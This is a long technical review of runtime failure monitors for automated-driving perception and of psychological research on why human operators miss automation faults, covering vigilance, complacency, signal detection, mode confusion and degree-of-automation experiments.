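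Rule-based monitors check whether the car is within its designed scope by comparing its map position, speed and weather readings with the permitted ranges. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, a 2025 paper on safety arguments for automated vehicles, divides this check into classifying the current conditions correctly and then comparing them with what the scope permits. The comparison is easy, but classifying fog or worn paint is itself a perception problem.

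### Detection rate, false alarms and AUROC

The detection rate is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of moments without a failure that trigger one. Lowering the warning score needed to trigger an alarm raises both rates. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen moment without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

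SelfOracle, an early monitor for simulated driving, shows how much the alarm threshold matters. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) trained three driving networks in normal conditions and ran them in 72 simulations, most of which added darkness, rain, snow or fog. SelfOracle averaged reconstruction error over several frames so that one odd image would not trigger an alarm. The team fitted a gamma distribution (a skewed bell curve for positive numbers) to the errors from normal driving and set the threshold at the value that only 5%, or only 1%, of those errors should exceed. An alarm counted as a success only if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

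| Intended false-alarm rate | Crashes and road departures predicted | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, altered conditions | Share of alarms that were true, altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

Both rows are for the type of autoencoder with the highest detection rate at the 5% setting. At the 1% setting, a simpler type predicted slightly more of the crashes and road departures (60%). The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1% for the 77% result, but its results table does not support this. The false-alarm rates apply to three-second windows, so in ordinary driving 4.6% means roughly one false alarm a minute, and 0.2% means one every 25 minutes. The long warning times are partly due to the simulator, where the weather worsened gradually and provided early signs of trouble.

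Grewal and colleagues later tested two methods in the same simulator, with more than 250 failures. The methods predicted 6–15% more failures than SelfOracle and a monitor based on the network's attention maps, and the ensembles raised no false alarms. This is a clear improvement, but about 70 simulations are far too few to show that the false-alarm rate would be tolerable in daily driving.

### Why most alarms would be false

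Suppose 1 frame in 100,000 is a failure, and a monitor catches 95% of failures but raises a false alarm on 1% of the other frames. Ten million frames contain 100 failures, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also raises about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. At 20 frames a second, the driver would get a false alarm every five seconds on average.

In general, if p is the share of frames that are failures, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate:

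share of alarms that are true = dp / (dp + a(1 − p))

In this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 105,000 for half the alarms to be true.

This problem is hard to see in test sets because they contain so many failures. In the TRIM experiments, the detector missed at least one object in 15% of the test frames. With p at 15%, 94% of the same imaginary monitor's alarms would be true. AUROC does not reflect the difference because it does not depend on how rare failures are.

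### Pooling evidence over time

The calculation treats each frame as a separate decision, but a real monitor can wait for several warnings in a row, because a perception failure that matters usually lasts for many frames. Suppose each failure lasts one second, or 20 frames. At the same overall rate, one failure then occurs every 2 million frames, or about every 28 hours of driving. If false alarms are independent from frame to frame, three in a row occur by chance about once in a million frames, or twice for every real failure. If the monitor waited for five in a row, which takes only a quarter of a second, nearly every alarm would be true.

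False alarms tend to persist from frame to frame, as missed detections do, so this solution is wrong to treat them as independent. Waiting longer does not help with a false alarm that lasts as long as the rain that causes it.

Pooling frames brought only a small improvement in TRIM, in which Yatbaz and colleagues trained a monitor to predict when a lidar detector had missed a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. Giving the monitor four frames spread over 1.5 seconds instead of a single frame raised its AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. At a detection rate of 95%, the false-alarm rate fell from 82% to 76%. In a related version of the monitor, windows of up to 3.5 seconds brought little further gain in AUROC. These gains are far smaller than would be expected if errors in different frames were independent, although the monitor used only simple statistics of the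 detector's internal activity, and a richer one might gain more from the extra frames.

Pooling also uses up time that the driver needs. With a monitor in the chain, the margin from the first section becomes:

TLC at takeover = TLC at the moment of failure − detection delay − reaction time

The driver in that section's example had 3.2 seconds to spare. A monitor that needs 1.5 seconds of evidence before raising an alarm would cut this to 1.7 seconds. The more severe fault left 1.2 seconds, so the alarm would come after the car had crossed the line.

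*Progress Probes P^2* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots, formally defines the goal as keeping both the false-alarm rate and the average detection time low. Its average covers only the failures the monitor detects, so a monitor could look fast by catching only the obvious ones. Liang and colleagues avoid this by giving every missed failure a warning time of zero.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

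Many of these monitors detect unusual inputs as a proxy for network errors, but the two do not always coincide. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs until a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejected every brightened image would discard four correct answers for each wrong one.

The opposite error, accepting an image that the network gets wrong, is more dangerous. A network can be wrong about an ordinary image, and a detector of unusual inputs will accept that image. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector using the known labels of 27 test sets. Even when the unusual images showed entirely new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It missed more when the unusual images were altered versions of familiar ones.

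On the road, a detector of unusual images could miss a much larger share of errors than in these tests, because unusual images are rarer there. Suppose a hypothetical network is wrong about 5% of familiar images and all unusual ones. A perfect detector of unusual images would catch 95% of the network's errors if half the images were unusual, but only 17% if one in 100 were.

The alternative is to train a monitor on the network's actual mistakes. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, ran a YOLOv8 detector on about 64,000 photographs and labelled each one unsafe if the detector had missed anyone in it. They trained a monitor to predict the label by comparing the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model. When they set the monitor to reject about 5% of safe images, the detector found 85% of the people in the images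 that remained, up from 64% without a monitor. In rain, snow and fog the gain was smaller, from 66% to 71%. The monitor only flags images in which the detector has probably missed someone and doesn't locate the person, so a car would still have to decide how to respond.

### Recent monitors for driving

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) did something similar for lane-finding software in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. Liang and colleagues trained monitors for three end-to-end driving models in simulation to predict whether the car would crash, leave its route, or miss a red light or stop sign within the next two seconds. The AUROC scores below are comparable within a row but not between rows, because the tasks differ.

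| Study | What counts as a failure | Monitors not trained on failures | Best monitor trained on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Detector misses a person in an ordinary photograph | 0.53–0.54 | 0.93 |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | The same, in drawings, other unfamiliar styles and bad weather | 0.52–0.69 | 0.80 |
| Yatbaz and colleagues | Lidar detector misses a road user ahead | 0.42–0.62 | 0.70 |
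| Advani and colleagues | Detected lanes are more than 0.5 m off on average | 0.64–0.73 | 0.83 |
| Liang and colleagues | Crash or violation within two seconds | 0.50–0.81 | 0.83–0.87 |

Training on failures helped in every case. The lidar detector's confidence was worse than guessing at identifying frames with missed objects, probably because those frames tend to be crowded, and a crowded frame is more likely to contain at least one object detected with high confidence.

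The best lane monitor used only features of the finished lane lines, such as their curvature, width and confidence. Adding the network's internal features did not clearly improve it. This is encouraging for outside testers, who rarely have access to a network's internals. However, Advani and colleagues left out frames where no detected lane was close enough to a real one to count as a match, so the monitor's score does not cover some of the worst failures.

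For the end-to-end models, a threshold that gave false alarms on 5% of frames caught 50–73% of the failures. The average warning was 0.7–1.2 seconds with misses counted as zero, or about 1.4–1.7 seconds for the failures it caught. Automatic braking could use that time, but a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would have almost none left. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Liang and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test routes. When they fixed the thresholds in advance, the trained monitor caught 44% of one model's failures, while the simple check of consistency over time caught 60%.

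### Shared blind spots

A monitor built on a network's own features can detect only differences that those features capture. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so it gave the two similar features, and a distance score separated dogs from the familiar categories with an AUROC of only 0.54. In a larger test with 14 networks, using thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, confidence and energy scores also accepted more than 60% of unusual ones on average.

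Ensembles have a related weakness because the copies learn from the same data. The more data they have, the more closely their outputs match, even on things absent from that data. If every copy has learned to follow the brightest line, they will all follow it even when it is the wrong one. An autoencoder learns its own features, but usually from the same images as the driving network. Its error is also an average over the whole image, so a few metres of faded paint may hardly change it.

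Some newer driving models write out their reasoning before they plan a path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) introduces a monitor that checks whether the path matches the manoeuvre described. This can catch a model that describes braking and then accelerates. If the model has misread the scene, though, the description and the path may both be wrong and still match.

A monitor with different training data or a different sensor should share fewer blind spots with the system it checks. Zimmermann and colleagues use DINO for this purpose, which requires running a second large network in real time. But any learned monitor has limits of its own. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes learned detectors from its method because each would need its own designed scope and safety case.

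Rule-based checks avoid that regress, but they cover only conditions that someone thought to specify and that the car can measure. At Mountain View, the relevant condition was the faded line, which the car would have had to assess with the same camera that lost the lane. An up-to-date, detailed lane map might have revealed the error as the car entered the triangle, if the car could locate itself to within about a metre.

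## Theories of why operators miss faults

Runtime monitors miss many failures, so operators have to catch those failures. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people miss visible faults, and these reasons call for different remedies. Shorter shifts should help if attention declines over time, but an operator who is wrong about what the automation can do will miss the same fault even when well rested.

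### The jobs that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problem, based mainly on chemical plants and other process industries. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks they don't know how to automate. Operators are then left mostly to monitor the automation and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

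Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with very few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Someone who has only monitored for a long time may control the process like a beginner. If it then swings, they can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy control. They also lack an up-to-date picture of the process. A driver may have two seconds to form one, whereas the manual operators Bainbridge described might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

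Monitoring is hard because engineers install automation to do a job better than a person can, then ask a person to check its work. If a computer weighs more variables, and faster, than the operator can follow, the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. The automation may also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a slow puncture pulls a car to the right, and lane centring steers slightly left to keep it straight. The driver feels no drift until the steering reaches its limit, and by then the tyre may be nearly flat. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

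Alarms can stop working, so someone has to notice when they do. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't guarantee that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge bases her argument on earlier studies and reports no new experiment. She mainly predicts that people who only monitor a system will become worse at recovering from its faults than people who regularly control it. Today's drivers are an imperfect test of this, because most of them learned in cars they had to steer themselves. Bainbridge saw the same problem in automated plants, where the first operators were former manual operators with skills that later generations would lack. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

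### Vigilance: too little to do or too much

Bainbridge also thought that even a highly motivated person could not effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. This claim goes back to Norman Mackworth, whom the British air force asked in 1943 to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his experiment, in which people watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

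Monitoring therefore does not stop working at half an hour. The curve is also a group average that few individuals follow closely. In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) defend the more modest claim that perfect vigilance is impossible.

According to resource-depletion theory, the decline occurs because hard mental work uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the person can replenish it. The theory predicts a steeper decline when the task is more demanding or the person is short of sleep, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies that found both. Underload theory attributes the decline to boredom, which lets attention drift from the task, often towards the person's own thoughts. It therefore predicts a steeper decline when the task is less demanding. Some studies have found this too, and in others a more varied or engaging task improved performance.

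These results may be reconcilable if people do best at a moderate level of demand. A study of three levels found that performance declined over time at low and high demand but not in between, though this doesn't always replicate. Another possibility, the resource-control theory, is that the supply of attention stays constant but the ability to keep it on the task weakens. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* reports that vigilance and executive control decline together. However, according to Hemmerich and colleagues, the correlation between the declines is fairly small, and another study found no loss of control.

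Offering people money looks like a good way to decide between the theories, because a reward can't restore depleted attention but can give a bored person a reason to concentrate. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* used this test, and its result favours the boredom theory. But Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards can produce only a brief improvement, which a depletion theorist could explain as the use of an emergency reserve. One proposal identifies this reserve as glycogen, a form of sugar stored in the brain. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that early underload theories, for their part, couldn't explain why people find such undemanding tasks tiring and stressful.

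In August 2026, Robison, Flores and Rudd wrote in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* that the field still lacked a consensus. Some of the disagreement may come from treating vigilance as a single ability. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish deciding whether a rare event has occurred from responding quickly to an obvious signal. A driver needs the first ability to notice a silent failure and mostly the second to respond to a takeover request, and drivers who do well at one may not do well at the other.

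### Complacency and automation bias

Vigilance theories concern people who try to keep watch but detect less. An operator may also decide, perhaps without realising it, to watch less.

In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays a central part. In both, the operator pays too little attention to evidence that could contradict the automation. Each time the operator skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next one seems more reasonable.

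The theory predicts the most misses when the automation has been consistently reliable and other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Laboratory multitask experiments broadly support this. Parasuraman and Manzey also include cases in which the operator looked directly at the evidence but did not take it in. Such cases occur, but including them makes the theory harder to refute, because eye-tracking records of regular checks no longer count as evidence against it. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer model of the process, on the grounds that researchers understood the conditions for complacency well but lacked a strong accompanying psychological theory.

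### When looking less is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, argued in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the real problem may be poor design (quoted in *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance). An operator with several things to watch should look rarely at the one that rarely fails, and so will sometimes miss a fault. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that the operator looked less often than was best.

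A simple model shows what this involves. Suppose a fault can be corrected only within T seconds of starting, and the operator takes an instant, perfectly accurate glance every D seconds. If D is longer than T:

chance of missing a fault = 1 − T/D

With the six seconds available at Mountain View and a glance every ten seconds, the operator would miss 40% of faults. Whether that is too many depends on the costs. An extra glance is worth making if

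fault rate × T × cost of a miss > cost of the glance

If there is one fault every 100 hours and T is six seconds, a glance has a 1 in 60,000 chance of catching a fault. Looking is then justified only if missing a fault is more than 60,000 times as bad as having to glance. A crash into a concrete barrier obviously is that bad, but a spoiled tin of paint may not be.

Moray and Inagaki are right that missing a fault does not by itself prove complacency. Their objection is weaker for driving, where a glance takes little effort and a missed fault can kill. But a driver who looks away may have reasonable priorities and a mistaken idea of how often faults occur, in which case better information would help more than an instruction to concentrate.

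*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied such a cost model to earlier data from a flight simulation. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Similarly, in the simple model above, the best interval between glances is T whatever the fault rate, as long as glances are worth making at all. Participants with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, which looks like complacency. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have grown as the automation remained reliable.

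### Signal detection: rare faults and cautious operators

Even an operator who never looks away has to decide what counts as a fault. In signal detection theory, each moment gives the operator an impression of how much the scene looks like a fault. These impressions vary, and those from real faults overlap with those from normal operation. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the operator can tell the two apart. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations.

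The operator responds when an impression is strong enough, and the criterion β defines how strong. At β = 10, for example, the operator responds only to impressions at least ten times as likely to come from a fault as from normal operation. If correct decisions cost nothing and p is the share of moments with a fault, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

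The hit rate, or share of faults that the operator catches, is then

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − ln β / d′)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

This example assumes that the operator's eyesight and effort stay the same, that d′ = 2, and that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If one moment in 100 contains a fault, β is 99/100, ln β is close to zero, and the hit rate is Φ(1.0), or 84%. If one moment in 10,000 contains a fault, β is about 100, ln β is 4.6, and the hit rate is Φ(−1.3), or 10%.

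| Fault rate | Best β | Faults caught | False alarms in normal moments | Cost saved compared with never responding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 84% | 16% | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 44% | 1.6% | 28% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.05% | 5% |

At the lowest fault rate, an operator who kept the old criterion would still catch 84% of faults, but would also raise a false alarm in 16% of normal moments, and the total cost would be 17 times higher. The small saving in the last column may matter more for everyday behaviour. When faults are this rare, even perfect use of the evidence lowers the total cost by only 5% compared with ignoring the system, so the operator gains little by watching.

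These figures depend heavily on how much worse a miss is assumed to be than a false alarm. If a miss were 10,000 times as bad, the best hit rate at one fault in 10,000 moments would return to 84%. A driver who compares a fatal crash with an unnecessary touch of the brakes might well choose a ratio that high. The calculation shows that misses can rise without any loss of attention, but it doesn't excuse a driver who misses nine faults in ten.

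Experiments can also test the theory. If people miss more faults because they have become more cautious, their false alarms should fall along with their hits. If only hits fall, sensitivity has fallen. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one study in which the decline over time came from greater caution, lower sensitivity and momentary lapses. Later studies with the same method confirmed only the caution and the lapses. This suggests that a good part of the classic vigilance decrement may be a change in willingness to respond. Such a change would also fit the shape of Mackworth's curve if people start out expecting frequent signals and quickly learn how rare they are.

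### Waiting for the automation to act

Drivers often do respond, but too late. *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2019) models this delay for adaptive cruise control, which normally slows the car when the vehicle ahead brakes.

As a driver closes on another vehicle, its image grows. The growth rate divided by the size of the image is called looming, and it rises as a collision gets closer. In the model, the driver responds to the difference between actual and expected looming, ε, and adds up this evidence over time:

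dA/dt = kε − m + noise

The driver brakes when the accumulated evidence, A, reaches 1. The gain k is the weight given to looming, and m stands for all other evidence for and against braking. If the driver expects no looming, and m and the noise are zero, the driver brakes when the gap has shrunk to e^(−1/k) of its original length. With k = 2.7, the value that best fitted five earlier studies of manual driving, the driver brakes when the gap has shrunk by 31%.

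Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues considered two reasons why cruise control might delay a driver's braking. In the looming-prediction model, the driver expects the car to brake, and therefore expects the some looming that occurs even when the system works. Only looming above the expected level counts as evidence. If actual looming is 0.20 per second and the driver expects 0.12, evidence builds up at only 40% of the normal rate. In the lower-gain model, monitoring makes the driver less alert, which reduces the gain, k. At k = 1.1, the driver waits to brake until the gap has shrunk by 60%.

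To compare the models, the team had 49 people follow a van in a simulator, first with ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for traffic, and then with adaptive cruise control. The adaptive system failed silently in two of six braking events. Drivers braked much later in these failures than with ordinary cruise control. Under the lower-gain model, this extra delay should shrink markedly when the van brakes harder. The delay was smaller under harder braking, but the difference was not statistically significant.

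The lower-gain model fitted the full spread of reaction times better, even after a standard penalty for its extra adjustable parameter, but the looming-prediction model predicted the average delays without being fitted to the failure data. The looming-prediction model also fits drivers' written accounts. Just over half first realised that something was wrong because the car did not brake as they expected, although 18% never noticed a failure. Drivers reacted faster to the second failure than to the first, which could be because they had come to expect less of the system or because the fright of the first failure had made them more alert. The adaptive drive always came last, so tiredness may have added to the delay. Lower gain and looming prediction could easily both be at work in the same driver.

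The same reasoning applies to steering, where the driver may discount a drift that the car usually corrects. Mole and colleagues have fitted a model to steering responses after silent failures. *Modeling Driver Behavior During Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (2021) also emphasises visual cues in its models of braking and steering. Expectation could explain some test-track crashes in which drivers hit obstacles they were looking at.

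### Wrong mental models and mode confusion

An operator's expectations are only as good as their mental model, their idea of how the automation works and what it will do next. *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people commonly overestimate what current cars can do. Instruction doesn't always help. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues gave participants a written manual and guided training, but excluded one who still did not understand how ordinary cruise control worked.

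The operator can also be wrong about what the automation is doing. In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this problem, called mode confusion, among airline pilots, whose autopilots had many modes and could switch between them without a direct command. Pilots then have to keep track of the system's own changes as well as their instructions to it. Pilots who are sure of the mode have little reason to check the display, which may show that they are wrong.

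The crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992 can be explained in more than one way. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of complacency research, follows an earlier writer in citing it as an example of pilots relying too much on automation. French investigators could not establish the cause for certain, but they thought the crew had likely confused two descent modes. The display showed "33" for both a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, which was about four times as fast at the aircraft's speed. If the crew thought they had chosen the angle, they were mistaken about the mode, whether or not they also checked too little.

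Wrong mental models may not be the most common reason operators miss faults. Gawron summarises a classification of 143 incidents, mostly from pilots' own reports. Failure to monitor was the largest category, and its most common cause was distraction by another task. However, pilots may find it easier to report that they were distracted than to recognise that they had misunderstood the system. The Mountain View crash is a clearer counterexample to the mental-model explanation, because the driver knew about the fault and where it happened.

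### Rival predictions

| Explanation | When misses should increase | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Resource depletion | The watch is long and demanding | Making the task harder does not speed up the decline |
| Underload | The watch is long and dull | A more engaging task brings no improvement |
| Complacency | Automation has been reliable and other tasks compete | Operators who miss faults were checking as often as the costs justify |
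| Cautious criterion | Faults are rare or false alarms are costly | Hits fall but false alarms do not |
| Expected action | The hazard looks like one that the automation usually handles | Drivers are just as slow when they know the automation will not act |
| Wrong mental model | The system's limits or current mode differ from what the operator believes | Operators with correct beliefs miss just as many faults |

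Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they predict different effects from planting harmless artificial faults to keep operators alert. If operators miss faults because they are too cautious about reporting them, they should catch more real faults but also raise more false alarms. If they are bored, almost any interesting task should work as well as artificial faults. If their attention is already depleted, the extra work could make matters worse. Bainbridge opposed artificially increasing the rate of computer failure on the grounds that operators would stop trusting the system.

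## Laboratory experiments on monitoring automation

Psychologists test theories of monitoring by building a small automated task, making the automation fail at chosen moments and counting how many people notice. Much of the early evidence comes from one computer task modelled loosely on a pilot's work.

### A cockpit on a desktop computer

The Multi-Attribute Task Battery, which NASA published in 1990, puts three jobs on one screen. The participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the centre of a window, switches pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level, and watches four gauges for temperature and pressure. Each gauge's pointer normally wobbles around the middle of the scale, but during a malfunction the centre of its movement shifts to one side.

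Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe an experiment in which a computer monitored the gauges while the participant did the other two tasks. When the automation detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. When the automation failed, no red light came on and a green "OK" light stayed lit. The participant then had ten seconds to notice the fault from the pointer and press a key, after which the gauge returned to normal by itself. Participants got feedback only for correct responses, so someone who missed a fault would probably never find out.

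### Constant and changing reliability

The experiment had 24 participants, who each completed four 30-minute sessions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block.

| Automation | Malfunctions it caught per block | Left for the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 (56%) | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

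The team expected people with constant automation to form a fixed opinion of it early on and then stop checking. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the results, along with those of a second experiment, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). The two experiments had 40 participants in total. On average, people with variable automation caught 82% of its failures, while people with constant automation caught 33%. The gap became clear after about 20 minutes. When the automation stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes of the final session, the constant group improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the variable group.

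The glance model from the previous section can convert these detection rates into glance intervals. Assuming ten seconds to catch each fault and that every glance at a faulty gauge reveals the fault, a detection rate of 33% corresponds to one glance every 30 seconds, and a rate of 82% to one every 12 seconds.

Despite the extra glances, the variable group did as well as the constant group at tracking and fuel management. This partly answers Moray and Inagaki's objection that a person who misses faults may be dividing attention sensibly. If the variable group could watch the gauges more closely without doing worse at the other tasks, the constant group was probably watching them too little. With only 24 people, though, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference in performance on those tasks.

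The experiment's instructions are a weakness because they may well explain why the constant group's detection rate was so low. The experimenters told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because the gauges were automated, but also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch its failures. Both groups heard the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the difference between the groups.

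More surprisingly, people using automation with constant low reliability did no better than those using automation with constant high reliability. The low-reliability group faced three and a half times as many faults, so it should have caught a larger share if operators miss faults because they are rare. The complacency theory also predicts more misses with the more reliable automation. Again, the groups were small. In a later experiment with 120 non-pilots, Singh, Tiwari and Singh did find more complacency when reliability was constant and high.

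People and automation together caught about 95% of malfunctions in the variable condition and, if the 33% average applies there, 92% in the constant high-reliability condition. Worse automation with a more attentive person therefore did slightly better. But a system that caught 99% of malfunctions would outperform both pairs even if its operator caught none of the rest, so this result gives little reason to build worse automation.

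In the second experiment, people who only had to watch the gauges caught failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. They could evidently see the faults and stay attentive over sessions of this length. The misses in the first experiment therefore had a lot to do with the competing tasks.

### A single failure

Even the most reliable automation in these experiments failed every five minutes on average. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman used the same task battery to study a single failure that came either early or late in a 30-minute session. Among people doing all three tasks, fewer caught the late failure than the early one.

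Experiments of this kind need many participants, because each person yields only one result, caught or missed. If 10 out of 20 people catch the failure, the true detection rate could be from about 30% to 70%. The experimenter can't repeat the test on the same people, since anyone who has noticed one failure will be looking for another.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, had participants fly a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. They also tested whether participants could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, and monitoring got worse as participants gained experience with the system.

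People also monitored worse when the displays required more thought. Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, reports that performance on the harder tasks kept falling with experience. These results suggest that boredom isn't the whole explanation, because a more demanding display should hold a bored person's attention better.

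Participants who trusted the automation more also monitored it less well. But reliable automation both raises trust and gives people fewer reasons to look, so the correlation alone can't show whether lowering trust would improve monitoring.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

The battery experiments varied how often automation failed. Designers also have to decide how much of a task to automate, which researchers call the degree of automation. A diagnostic aid might only display the relevant readings, or it might also name the fault, recommend a repair and carry it out.

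Under the lumberjack effect, a higher degree of automation should improve performance while the automation works but worsen it when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of a system that helps surgeons find their way around the body. The more the system does, the faster and more accurate the surgeon should be when it works, and the greater the harm should be if it makes an error.

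Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested this prediction in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by how well people performed, treating statistically insignificant differences as ties. They calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are reversed and 0 if they are unrelated.

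| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Situation awareness means knowing what state a system is in and what it is likely to do next. All four averages have the predicted sign, although the one for workload narrowly missed statistical significance. The method ignores the size of each effect, so an experiment that compares two systems can score only −1, 0 or +1.

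The meta-analysis also proposed a critical boundary between automation that only analyses information and automation that chooses actions. When the two systems being compared fell on either side of this boundary, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This suggests that designers should let automation interpret the data but leave the choice of action to a person.

There is little evidence for the rule. Of the six experiments that crossed the boundary, only two measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same Berlin group. One, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), found difficulties in returning to manual control only with the most automated aid, which carried out repairs as well as recommending them. That would put the boundary one step later than the meta-analysis did.

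### Nuclear plant operators and the lumberjack dispute

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to skilled people in complex workplaces. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had participants who weren't students. Two of these tested military personnel, one tested air traffic controllers and one tested airline pilots. Only the air traffic experiment measured performance after a breakdown, and it didn't record worse performance with more automation.

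In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) also reanalysed four older studies in nuclear plant simulators. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power, and operators helped when systems failed. Experts searched the data for moments when operators had lost track of the plant and examined 17 probable cases, but performance had not suffered as expected. When the researchers tried to score six scenarios from a 1998 study by degree of automation, they could justify almost any ranking. A theory that depends on the degree of automation will be hard to use if that degree is so hard to measure in real work.

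The other two studies, both from 2002, tested computer systems that guide operators through written procedures. In the first, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on performance after failures. The slides' summary table lists the participants as licensed operators, but an earlier slide describes most of them as engineers. They worked alone and did not have to use the system. The reported statistics also suggest there were only about six participants, so the study is weak evidence that automated procedures have no effect after failures.

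The second study is more important. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) studied licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator with different degrees of automation. With more automation, the crews performed no worse when something failed, and their situation awareness rose. The rise in situation awareness directly contradicts the lumberjack model, though it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05).

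Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied, and their most serious objection is that the automation in the experiment never failed. The "failure" was a plant valve that did not close, while the procedure system kept working. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, and a more capable aid might help more. The lumberjack model concerns what happens when the aid itself stops or gives bad advice.

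They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, for which operators judged how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning defend the measure on the grounds that it responded as expected to changes in the scenario.

The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test both halves of the trade-off. According to Wickens and colleagues, eight crews in each condition may also have been too few. The operators' own ratings fitted the model, because operators reported more trouble staying in touch with the task when the automation did more. Jamieson and Skraaning gave more weight to performance, which had not worsened.

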